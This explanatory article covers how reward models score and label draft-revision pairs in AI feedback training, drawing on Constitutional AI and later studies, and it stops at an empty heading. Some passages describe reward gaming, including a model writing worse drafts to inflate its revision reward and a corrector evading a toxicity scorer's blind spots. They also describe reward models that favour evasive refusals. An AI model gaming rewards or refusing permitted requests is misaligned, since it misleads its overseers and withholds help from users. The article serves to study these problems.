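# Reward models as critics: scoring and labelling revisions in AI feedback training

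## Reward models, revisions and AI feedback

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that a human judge is more likely to choose. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for that judge. Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.

Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains language models on people's choices between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the method in three steps: fine-tune a language model on example answers, train a reward model, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

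AI feedback replaces some or all human judges with a model. In one common arrangement, a language model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. A reward model scores the draft and the revision, and a rule turns the two scores into a label such as "better", "worse" or "discard". The remaining revisions become training data, so errors in the scores carry over into the next model.

### Learning a score from comparisons

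Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. A typical training example for a reward model therefore holds one prompt and two responses, one the judge chose and one the judge rejected.

The mathematics dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how strengths become scores. Write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, positive or negative, and divide top and bottom by A's strength. The result is

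P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the difference between the two scores. Training uses the negative logarithm of that probability as its loss, the quantity that the training process tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score the same, 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Widening an already large lead barely reduces the loss, while scoring the rejected response much higher than the chosen one makes the loss large. The network that produces the scores is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number.

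The formula also implies that a judge would pick the higher-scoring response about 62 percent of the time when its lead is 0.5 points, about 73 percent when the lead is 1, and about 88 percent when it is 2. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic paper, equates one point of preference-model score with about 174 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

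These percentages describe how often judges would agree, not how much better one response is. A small correction that every reader notices can earn a wider gap than a deeper improvement that divides the judges. Anthropic's crowdworkers could record how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Meta added a term for strength of preference to the loss for its Llama 2 models, then removed it for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the benefit shrank with scale. The percentages are also only what the scores imply, and separate evidence is needed to establish calibration, meaning whether real judges choose at those rates.

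### A score with no fixed zero

Suppose a reward model scores a draft at 1.2 and its revision at 2.2. Now add 50 to both. The revision still leads by 1, the implied probability is still 73 percent, and the loss is exactly what it was. In general, let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x alone, and add it to the score of every response to that prompt:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

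A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels when two of those responses are compared, even if it is 50 for one prompt and −3 for the next. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions differing only by such a term imply the same preferences. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that Bradley–Terry training leaves the offset unconstrained.

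The original Bradley–Terry model has a milder version of this freedom. In a sports league where chains of results link every team to every other, the results determine the scores up to one constant for the whole league, which statisticians fix by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero. Reward-model data usually lacks such links between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if judges compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

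A trained network still gives every response a definite score, since one set of weights handles all the prompts, but the comparisons don't directly constrain the overall level of the scores for a given prompt. Lambert's equations yield a probability only when there are two responses to compare, although he at one point loosely describes a reward model's output as a probability that a text is of high quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is stricter, and denies that a single score has any intrinsic probabilistic meaning. When Anthropic's researchers checked a preference model for gender bias, the scores were "not directly meaningful" alone, so they compared the scores of sentences that were identical except for paired words, such as "mother" and "father".

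### From draft to training data

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known version of the loop in *Constitutional AI*. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and prompts that crowdworkers had written to get it to say something harmful. One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

The model's draft complied with the request and recommended an app. The researchers then gave the model a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it answered that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next, they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the revision, the model advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble. A prompt with a revision has the same form as a prompt with a draft, so the critique and revision steps can be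 repeated on the revision. The researchers ran these steps several times per prompt, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list, the "constitution". They then fine-tuned a model on the final revisions.

A reward model adds a scoring step and a labelling step before the training. For example, it might score the wifi draft −0.4 and the revision 1.6 (invented numbers). The margin is the revision's score minus the draft's score on the same prompt, which here is 2. The subtraction cancels the prompt's unknown constant. With a margin of 2, a judge should pick the revision about 88 percent of the time. A simple rule might label a revision "worse" if its margin is negative, "discard" if the margin is zero or more but below a minimum called the margin threshold, and "better" if it reaches that threshold.

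The reward model may have been trained on AI feedback too. In the second stage of *Constitutional AI*, a language model compared pairs of responses to harmful prompts and picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Those choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, were used to train the preference model that supplied the scores for reinforcement learning.

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to make training data for reward models. A large "teacher" model explains why a rejected answer is worse than a good one, then edits the rejected answer as lightly as it can. In the paper's example, a Python user wants the last element of a list L. The rejected answer recommends L[0], which returns the first element, and the revision changes only that part of the sentence, to L[-1]. The teacher then scores both versions, and the method keeps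 the pair only if the text changed enough and the score rose enough. The teacher scores as a language-model judge, a general model instructed to grade, whereas other pipelines use a trained reward model.

### What each training method needs from a label

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce each response token by token, so the label is needed only to choose which responses are good enough to include. Lambert describes a widespread form of this, rejection sampling, in which developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, score them all and fine-tune on the top scorers. With revisions, developers train on those marked "better" and discard the drafts. However, a revision can be a real improvement on a terrible draft and still be a poor example to imitate, and developers can't rule this out from the margin between the two scores alone.

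Rafailov and colleagues devised direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A labelled revision provides such a pair, with the revision as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. A mediocre revision does less harm in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning, because the training signal is the contrast between the two responses. A reversed label does more harm, because DPO gives extra weight to pairs that the model currently orders against the label. This weighting helps when the label is right, but it amplifies the error when the label is wrong and the model had the order right.

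Reinforcement learning needs scores for responses that did not exist when the training pairs were labelled. The model in training writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The labelled pairs are used earlier, to train the reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the per-prompt constant to the scores does not change the best policy under that penalty.

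### Three meanings of "critic"

Researchers use the word "critic" for three different things, and papers on revision can involve all of them.

One kind of critic is a model that writes prose critiques that a reviser can act on, as in the wifi example. Developers have trained specialised models for this, including Shepherd and CritiqueLLM.

"Critic" can also mean a reward model, which outputs a number for a whole finished response and gives no reasons. The word has this meaning below.

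In the remaining sense, from reinforcement learning, a critic is a value function, a network that estimates at each point in an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, uses one as a baseline. In Lambert's example, a response eventually earns a reward of 0.73, while the value function's estimates climb from 0.45 near the start to 0.73 at the end. The early words get credit for the difference, 0.28, because the response turned out better than the estimate at that point. A value function learns from the current model's output, and its targets shift as that model changes, whereas a reward model normally stays fixed during scoring.

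*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which have a scoring layer, from generative ones, which produce their evaluations as text. Some systems do both. CLoud, for instance, trains a reward model to write a critique as well as return a score.

### Why revisions need labels

A model that has just identified a fault may still fail to fix it. Bai and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that the revision should be less harmful "if all works as expected". With the Python answer, a reviser might polish the sentence and leave L[0] in place, correct the index but add a false claim that the same notation works in every programming language, or return the text almost untouched. The two filters in *RM-Distiller* target failures of this sort. The minimum edit removes revisions that barely changed the text, and the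 minimum score gain removes those that changed it without improving the teacher's scores enough.

People could check each revision by hand, but this is expensive at scale. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, against less than a cent for a label from a language model. At those prices, labelling 100,000 revisions costs at least $100,000 by hand and under $1,000 by machine. Zhou and colleagues point out that calling a large judge model for every score is also slow and expensive, which is a reason to distil its judgements into a smaller reward model. People also struggle to evaluate complex behaviour from systems that outperform them, as Zhong and colleagues note.

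Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on about 63 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers did not expect the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but bias does not. A reward model that overrates some feature will overrate it in every revision where it appears. The dead links suggest that the rule understates human bias, though. They were a shared blind spot, and a reward model trained on choices that overlook broken links can learn to score one as an improvement.

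## What Constitutional AI measured when it scored revisions

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues used reward models to check whether repeated critique and revision made a model's answers less harmful. Whether the scores rose or fell depended on which quality each reward model was trained to score.

### How the researchers made and scored the revisions

Crowdworkers had written 42,496 red-team prompts, which are designed to draw out harmful answers. A language model generated 140,335 more, for a total of 182,831. For each prompt, a model that Anthropic had trained only for helpfulness wrote a draft, then critiqued and revised it four times, which comes to about 731,000 revisions across all prompts. Each round used one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added worked examples of both to its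 instructions.

Constitutional AI used three reward models, each with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to score responses to a set of red-team prompts. All three had learned from human comparisons rather than AI feedback. One learned from comparisons about harm, one from comparisons about helpfulness, and one from both. Each model scored the drafts and all four rounds of revisions.

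### What happened to the scores

Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, and so did the scores from the combined model. Helpfulness scores fell.

An example in the paper's appendix follows one answer through four rounds of critique and revision. The prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The draft recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items such as candy and gum. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks and assistance programmes. In the second critique, the model describes that answer as perfect, and the second revision barely changes it. The third revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. In the fourth critique, the model writes that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the prompt doesn't mention children. The fourth revision then leaves out any mention of the law.

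Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other samples. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and any later improvement was harder to see, but the harmlessness scores kept rising. Some of the rise may reflect real but subtle improvement, but the researchers advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" because reward-model scores become less calibrated at high values. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an earlier Anthropic paper, reported that reward models were less accurate when both responses scored highly. Such responses tend to have similar scores and differ in subtle ways, and the training data contained few of them. The third and fourth revisions of an answer are likely to be such a pair.

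Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, possibly because many of the 16 were variations on the same general instruction. The researchers still preferred a longer list because they expected it to produce more varied revisions, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this.

The researchers also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models got higher harmlessness scores when they wrote a critique first, but for large models it made little difference. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts, so a high score for a revision is weak evidence that the critique behind it was sound. The researchers still kept the critiques, partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

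### What the scores did not decide

Anthropic did not use these scores to choose training data. The first stage of training used revisions from all four rounds without a reward model to filter them, so a fourth revision was included even if it was worse than the third. The paper's introduction mentions only the final revisions, but its methods section specifies all of them. The researchers also mixed in ordinary answers to 135,296 helpfulness prompts to keep the model useful.

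In the second stage, the newly fine-tuned model generated two new responses to each red-team prompt, and a separate "feedback model", usually a language model with no further training, judged which was less harmful. The feedback model's probabilities for the two responses became the label, though one variant clamped them. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which were used alongside 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The researchers never labelled a revision as better or worse than its own draft.

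The experiment therefore measured how revision changes a score, but not whether selecting revisions by score produces a better model, since there was no filtered dataset to compare with the unfiltered one. Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation found the one trained on unfiltered revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm. They also found it less helpful than either.

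### The trait decides the label

On a red-team prompt, the more helpful answer is often more harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* describes reward models trained on mixtures of about 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 percentage points. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did "significantly worse than chance" on the other. A model whose scores were unrelated to harm would pick the less harmful response about half the time. One that does much worse systematically prefers the wrong response, so reversing its labels would make them more accurate.

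Human judges can also reverse their ranking when the criterion changes. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer. The more complete and better organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

The grocery-store example shows how this affects labelling. Suppose two reward models score the draft, which explains how to steal, and the first revision, which suggests food banks. The scores below are invented, and the margin threshold is 1.

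| Reward model | Draft | Revision | Margin | Implied chance that a judge picks the revision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 97% | better |
| Helpfulness | 0.9 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 23% | worse |

Each reward model has correctly predicted the answer to a different question. If a developer turned these labels into preference pairs for DPO, the first pair would train a model to discourage theft and the second would train it to give advice on stealing.

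A developer who cares about both traits has to decide how much each one counts. If w is the weight on harmlessness and 1 − w the weight on helpfulness, the combined margin is

3.5w − 1.2(1 − w) = 4.7w − 1.2

If w is below about 0.26, the combined margin is negative and the label is "worse". If w is above about 0.47, the margin passes the threshold of 1 and the label is "better". In between, the margin is positive but below the threshold, and the label is "discard". The texts and the threshold are the same in all three cases. A reward model trained on mixed data makes a similar trade-off, but the developer sets it indirectly by choosing the mixture. Anthropic's researchers suggested that such a model may in effect learn to recognise the kind of request first and then apply the matching standard. Their larger reward models were less sensitive to the mixture than smaller ones.

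The name of a trait can be a misleading guide to what its score measures. To collect the harmlessness data, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses, and treated the other as the better one. This taught reward models what to avoid but very little about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Bai and colleagues later wrote that data from this period had likely caused their combined reward models to reward evasiveness, one of the habits *Constitutional AI* was meant to remove. Such a reward model might score a flat refusal above the revision that mentions food banks.

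### A reproduction with an 8-billion-parameter model

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, a Meta model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest. After basic instruction training, the model answered harmful prompts from Anthropic's public dataset, criticised its answers and revised them. Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the resulting conversations. As in the original first stage, no reward model checked the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the less harmful one. Zhang dropped the 3 percent of pairs without a clear preference and used about 5,000 of the rest for DPO.

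The finished model was safer than the instruction-trained baseline. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent. But the score on MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations on a 10-point scale, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that drop came in the second turn, where the score went from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with 6.84 to 6.63 in the first.

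The model also got stuck repeating itself in some outputs. In one case it kept thanking the user, offering further help and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had learned to repeat emojis and extended the pattern to whole sentences.

Zhang concluded that small models may lack the capacity for this kind of self-improvement, and that the 52-billion-parameter model avoided the problem because of its size. The experiment can't establish that, because it involved one model of one size and also differed from Anthropic's in the amount of data and the training algorithm. The emoji explanation is more specific and easier to test. In a later course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang used a stronger model to strip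 emojis and repeated endings from the data before training. The training curves looked stable, but the project did not test the finished model's safety, helpfulness or tendency to repeat itself.

A reward model trained on harmlessness might not have detected the emojis. A polite refusal followed by a row of smiling faces is much less harmful than a draft that helps with a crime, so it could score well above the draft and be labelled "better". Detecting the fault would require a reward model trained to penalise it, or a simple check for repeated text.

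### Newer tests on small models

Small models can fail at either the critique or the revision. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, ran one round of critique and revision on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first disabled the models' refusals of harmful requests, then tested them on 90 harmful prompts. The two models based on Llama improved most. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

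Disabling refusals may explain part of the difference, because it damaged some models more than others. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7 to 53.7 percent, close to chance, yet it could still classify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. A model may therefore recognise harm when choosing between options but miss it when writing a critique, which is one argument for labelling revisions in a separate step.

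*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) measured the change in quality between draft and revision on writing tasks, and found that a critique's usefulness also depends on which model does the revising. When Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on revisions in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), they used a 405-billion-parameter model to write both the critiques and the revisions instead of relying on a small model.

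Other results are more encouraging for small models. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's four rounds of revision on 1,000 adversarial prompts without any training. With GPT-5 as the judge, the share of harmful answers fell from 80.6 to 29.5 percent for Mistral 7B and from 57.3 to 14.9 percent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Mistral improved by more percentage points but still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the prompts.

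A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled more of the same Mistral answers harmful, at 94.1 percent before revision and 42.8 percent after. Both figures were more than 13 percentage points higher than the first judge's, but the improvement was about 51 points with either judge. For Qwen, the two judges' results differed more, with improvements of 42 and 47 points.

Delage and colleagues also tried a single round of revision in which the model received articles of the French penal code that matched the topic of the prompt. GPT-5 labelled 21.8 percent of Mistral's revised answers harmful, a smaller share than after four rounds with randomly drawn principles. The revision instructions also differed, so the relevance of the articles may not explain the whole improvement. The result still suggests that one revision targeted to the prompt's topic can reduce harmful answers more than several general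 ones.

In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model grade its own draft against each principle and revise only if a grade fell below 3 out of 5. For Mistral 7B, the rate of violated principles fell from 13.8 to 7.7 percent on one set of prompts and from 4.0 to 2.9 percent on another. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1-mini on revisions. Fine-tuning on 1,664 responses from the procedure raised its average score for following the principles from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. DPO on 1,364 pairs of drafts and revisions raised it only to 1.70, but that run used a much lower learning-rate setting, so the comparison does not show that such pairs are poor training data.

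The same group later trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to revise their drafts (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, 2026). They used reinforcement learning and rewarded a revision when a language-model judge preferred it to the draft. A model could exploit this reward by writing worse drafts, which would make its revisions look better. To prevent this, the researchers also had the judge compare each draft with one from the model as it was before this training, and penalised the model when its new draft lost. On principles that neither model had seen in training, the judge preferred their 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to a version trained with Constitutional AI in about 77 percent of comparisons.

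## Rules that turn scores into labels

After a reward model scores a draft and its revision, a labelling rule determines what happens to them. Developers use several rules, and two rules can produce quite different datasets from the same scores.

Suppose a reward model scores a draft and a revision for each of three prompts (the numbers are invented). The score rises from 0.4 to 1.9 for a packing list, from 1.6 to 1.8 for a cover letter, and from −2.0 to −0.5 for an answer to a tax question, so the margins are 1.5, 0.2 and 1.5.

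### Six rules and three prompts

The most permissive rule accepts any improvement. It takes both scores and labels the revision "better" if

r(revision) − r(draft) > 0

All three revisions pass. The rule wastes little data, but it treats the cover letter's gain of 0.2 the same as the gains of 1.5 in the other two. At a margin of 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that a judge would pick the revision only 55 percent of the time.

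A margin rule replaces the zero with the margin threshold, m:

r(revision) − r(draft) ≥ m

When m is 1, the packing list and the tax answer pass, but the cover letter does not. Raising m leaves fewer examples, with larger score gains.

A cut-off rule ignores the draft and looks only at the revision:

r(revision) ≥ c

With c set to 1.5, the packing list (1.9) and the cover letter (1.8) pass, and the tax answer (−0.5) fails. Only the packing list passes both this cut-off and the margin of 1. The margin rule keeps the tax answer, which may still be poor, and the cut-off rule keeps the cover letter, which the revision barely changed. The cover letter may be the better example for supervised fine-tuning, while the tax answer gives DPO a clearer contrast with its draft. Using one cut-off also assumes that 1.5 means the same for a tax question as for a cover letter, which Bradley–Terry training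 does not guarantee.

If the model writes several revisions of each draft, a developer can keep the one with the highest score. If the cover letter had two more revisions, scoring 1.1 and 1.4, the rule would pick the one that scored 1.8. Without that one, it would pick the revision that scored 1.4, even though the draft scored higher, because the rule always picks a revision. Developers can prevent this by including the draft as a candidate or by applying a margin threshold to the winner.

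The winner's score also tends to be too high. If five revisions are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, the top score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. A fixed margin threshold is therefore easier to pass by luck when there are more revisions.

Soft labels keep every pair and record how likely the revision is to be the better response:

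p = σ(r(revision) − r(draft))

The packing list and the tax answer get 0.82, and the cover letter gets 0.55. A model trained on these labels learns less from the cover letter, but the example stays in the dataset.

The remaining rule discards uncertain cases. A developer might drop every pair whose probability lies between 25 and 75 percent, which removes the cover letter. If the probability comes from the same two scores, this is a margin rule in different units, since 75 percent corresponds to a margin of 1.10. The lower limit also keeps pairs in which the revision scores far below its draft, with the revision confidently labelled "worse". Such a pair can still be useful in DPO, with the draft as the chosen response.

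| Rule | Packing list (0.4 to 1.9) | Cover letter (1.6 to 1.8) | Tax answer (−2.0 to −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | keep | keep | keep |
| Margin of at least 1 | keep | discard | keep |
| Cut-off score of 1.5 | keep | keep | discard |
| Soft label | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Discard from 25 to 75 percent | keep | discard | keep |

Using a second model to estimate uncertainty changes the rule for discarding uncertain cases. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a system that trains an estimator alongside the reward model. The estimator takes the prompt and both responses together and returns the probability that the preferred response is better, which the system uses to identify reliable pairs. If the tax revision led by 1.5 points on the reward model but the estimator returned only a 52 percent probability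 that it was better, a developer could drop the pair despite the wide margin.

### Training a corrector on improving pairs

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, built a training method on the any-improvement rule. A fixed language model, the generator, writes drafts, and a second model, the corrector, learns to rewrite them.

The generator first writes several outputs for each prompt, and a value function v assigns each output a number. These go into a pool. For any two outputs y and y′ to the same prompt, the algorithm forms a "value-improving pair" if

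v(y) < v(y′)

The lower-valued output y is the text to correct, and y′ is the target. The target can be a revision of y or a separate attempt at the same prompt. Using separate attempts allows training to start before the corrector has produced any revisions worth learning from.

Two separate attempts may have little in common, though, and the researchers wanted corrections that stay close to the original. The algorithm therefore samples some pairs more often than others. For a given y, the probability of choosing the target y′ is proportional to

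exp(α · [v(y′) − v(y)] + β · s(y, y′))

Here s measures how similar the two texts are, and the developer sets α and β to control how much improvement and similarity count. Suppose the packing-list draft, which scores 0.4, has two possible targets. One scores 1.9 and has a similarity of 0.3, and the other scores 1.5 and has a similarity of 0.9. If α is 1 and β is 0, the algorithm picks the higher-scoring target 60 percent of the time. If α and β are both 1, it picks the more similar target 55 percent of the time.

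The corrector then trains on the sampled pairs with supervised learning, learning to produce y′ from the prompt and y. Next, it rewrites outputs from the pool. The value function scores the rewrites, and they join the pool, from which new pairs are formed. The cycle of pairing, training and rewriting repeats. After training, the generator writes a draft and the corrector rewrites it one or more times.

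The value function v differed by task. For arithmetic, the models wrote short programs to solve word problems, and v was 1 if a program ran and printed the right answer and 0 otherwise. Every improving pair therefore went from 0 to 1, so the improvement term was the same for all targets and only similarity affected the sampling. Only the toxicity task used anything like a reward model. Its value came from the Perspective API, a learned toxicity scorer, and lower toxicity counted as an improvement.

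The arithmetic generator and corrector were both versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. In one problem, Jennifer spends 20 minutes a day grooming each of her two dachshunds, and the task is to find how many hours this takes in 30 days. The draft program multiplied the numbers and printed 1,200, the answer in minutes. The corrector added a line dividing by 60. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

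| Problem set | Drafts | After correcting every draft | After correcting only wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.0 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Four arithmetic datasets combined | 49.0 | 73.5 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K | 8.6 | 21.3 | 24.2 |

The last column requires information about which drafts are wrong, which is usually unavailable in deployment. The last two columns differ because the corrector broke some programs that were already correct. On the combined datasets, the difference is 4.7 points, or almost one in ten of the initially correct drafts.

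For toxicity, the researchers generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 test prompts. With GPT-2 alone, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 52.0 percent. With the corrector it was 2.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for a model trained by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, rose only from 11.31 to 11.81. However, the Perspective API supplied both the training values and the test scores. If the API misses some kinds of toxic text, the corrector could learn to produce them without raising its measured toxicity. The arithmetic results don't have this weakness, because scoring them only requires checking whether a program prints the right answer.

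Welleck and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On the combined arithmetic datasets, sampling the improving pairs uniformly instead of weighting them lowered accuracy only from 78.2 to 77.3 percent. Dropping the requirement that the target have a higher value lowered it to 62.4 percent. So most of the benefit came from getting the direction of each pair right, which is easy with a correctness check and harder with a learned score. The results were similar on a task with partial credit, where the weighting might matter more because values vary by degree. The models had to write a sentence containing a set of required words, and the share of words included fell from 94.6 percent to 93.5 without the weighting and to 91.8 without the direction requirement.

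A corrector can revise drafts from a much larger model than the one it trained with. The 1.3-billion-parameter corrector raised GPT-3's accuracy on the combined arithmetic datasets from 46.7 to 80.0 percent when it revised only wrong answers. Unlike an overall toxicity score, feedback in words can specify which attribute to reduce, such as profanity. Adding this feedback in the toxicity task lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.171 to 0.156.

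### Choosing among five refinements

Keeping the best of several revisions works only if the scorer can tell which one is best. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) measured this on summaries of Reddit posts. A person read a model's summary and described its most important shortcoming, and the model used that feedback to write five refinements.

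To choose among the five, the researchers used a language-model judge, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3. They asked it a yes-or-no question, such as whether the new text incorporated the feedback, and computed

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They wrote five versions of the question, averaged the scores and kept the refinement with the highest average.

Human evaluators then ranked the refinements. They preferred the judge's choice to a randomly selected refinement 56.0 ± 3.0 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance and the range is one standard error. Selections made with a single question won between 50.0 and 58.0 percent of the time. Choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65.0 ± 2.7 percent. The researchers treated length as a heuristic specific to this task and kept the averaged questions as their general method. That is reasonable for a method intended for many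 kinds of text, although length was the better selector for these summaries.

Training on the selected refinements still produced summaries as good as or better than those from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, probably largely because people had identified the fault before the judge chose a refinement. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model. Evaluators preferred those summaries to human-written ones about 50.8 percent of the time.

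A good selector also can't help if all the candidates are bad. Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models could remove specific offensive words from a sentence without changing anything else. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2 percent. If attempts were independent and every sentence equally hard, five tries would include at least one success about 91 percent of the time for the larger model and 35 percent for the smaller one. Even a perfect selector would therefore usually find no correct candidate among the smaller model's five attempts.

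### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Thresholds force a decision on every pair, and the cover letter at 1.6 and 1.8 shows why that can be awkward. A soft label avoids the decision by changing the loss. Let p be the label, the probability that the revision is better, and let Δ be the score gap between revision and draft in the reward model that is now being trained. The loss is

loss = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(Δ))

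It is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p, which means a gap of

Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

For the cover letter, where p is 0.55, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.2. Once the new model reaches that gap, the pair stops pushing the scores apart. With a hard label, p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even when the two responses are nearly equal. Soft labels also affect how hard each pair pushes at the start. When Δ is zero, the push is proportional to p − 0.5, so the packing list pushes about six times as hard as the cover letter.

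In the second stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used soft labels. They took p, the probability that one response is better than another, from the feedback model that compared the two, not from the margin between two reward-model scores. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, and the researchers attributed this to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

The probabilities became much less useful when the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering. Its reasoning usually stated which response it preferred, so the probability of that answer was close to 1 even in difficult cases. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. To address this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20 to 80 percent helped slightly and 40 to 60 percent helped more,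 so they used the narrower one for their main results.

The formula for Δ suggests why. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 points between two responses, compared with 1.39 for a label of 0.8 and 0.41 for a label of 0.6. Clamping limits the gap the reward model learns, and so limits how much extra reward a language model can gain by exaggerating whatever feature separates the responses. Over-trained models in the same project showed such exaggeration. Some were too harsh with users, and some added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

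Clamping removes most of the information that makes soft labels attractive. If nearly all the original probabilities are close to 0 or 1, nearly all the clamped ones are exactly 0.4 or 0.6. The labels then show which response won but not whether the case was close. In the three-prompt example, the packing list and the tax answer both fall from 0.82 to 0.60, while the cover letter stays at 0.55, so a clear improvement and a marginal one get similar labels. That loss matters less if the original probabilities were badly calibrated. The paper gives no figures for the different kinds of label and describes the gains in quality and variety as qualitative, so the 40–60 range is better understood as a setting that worked in one project than as a general recommendation.

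### Deciding whether a draft needs revising

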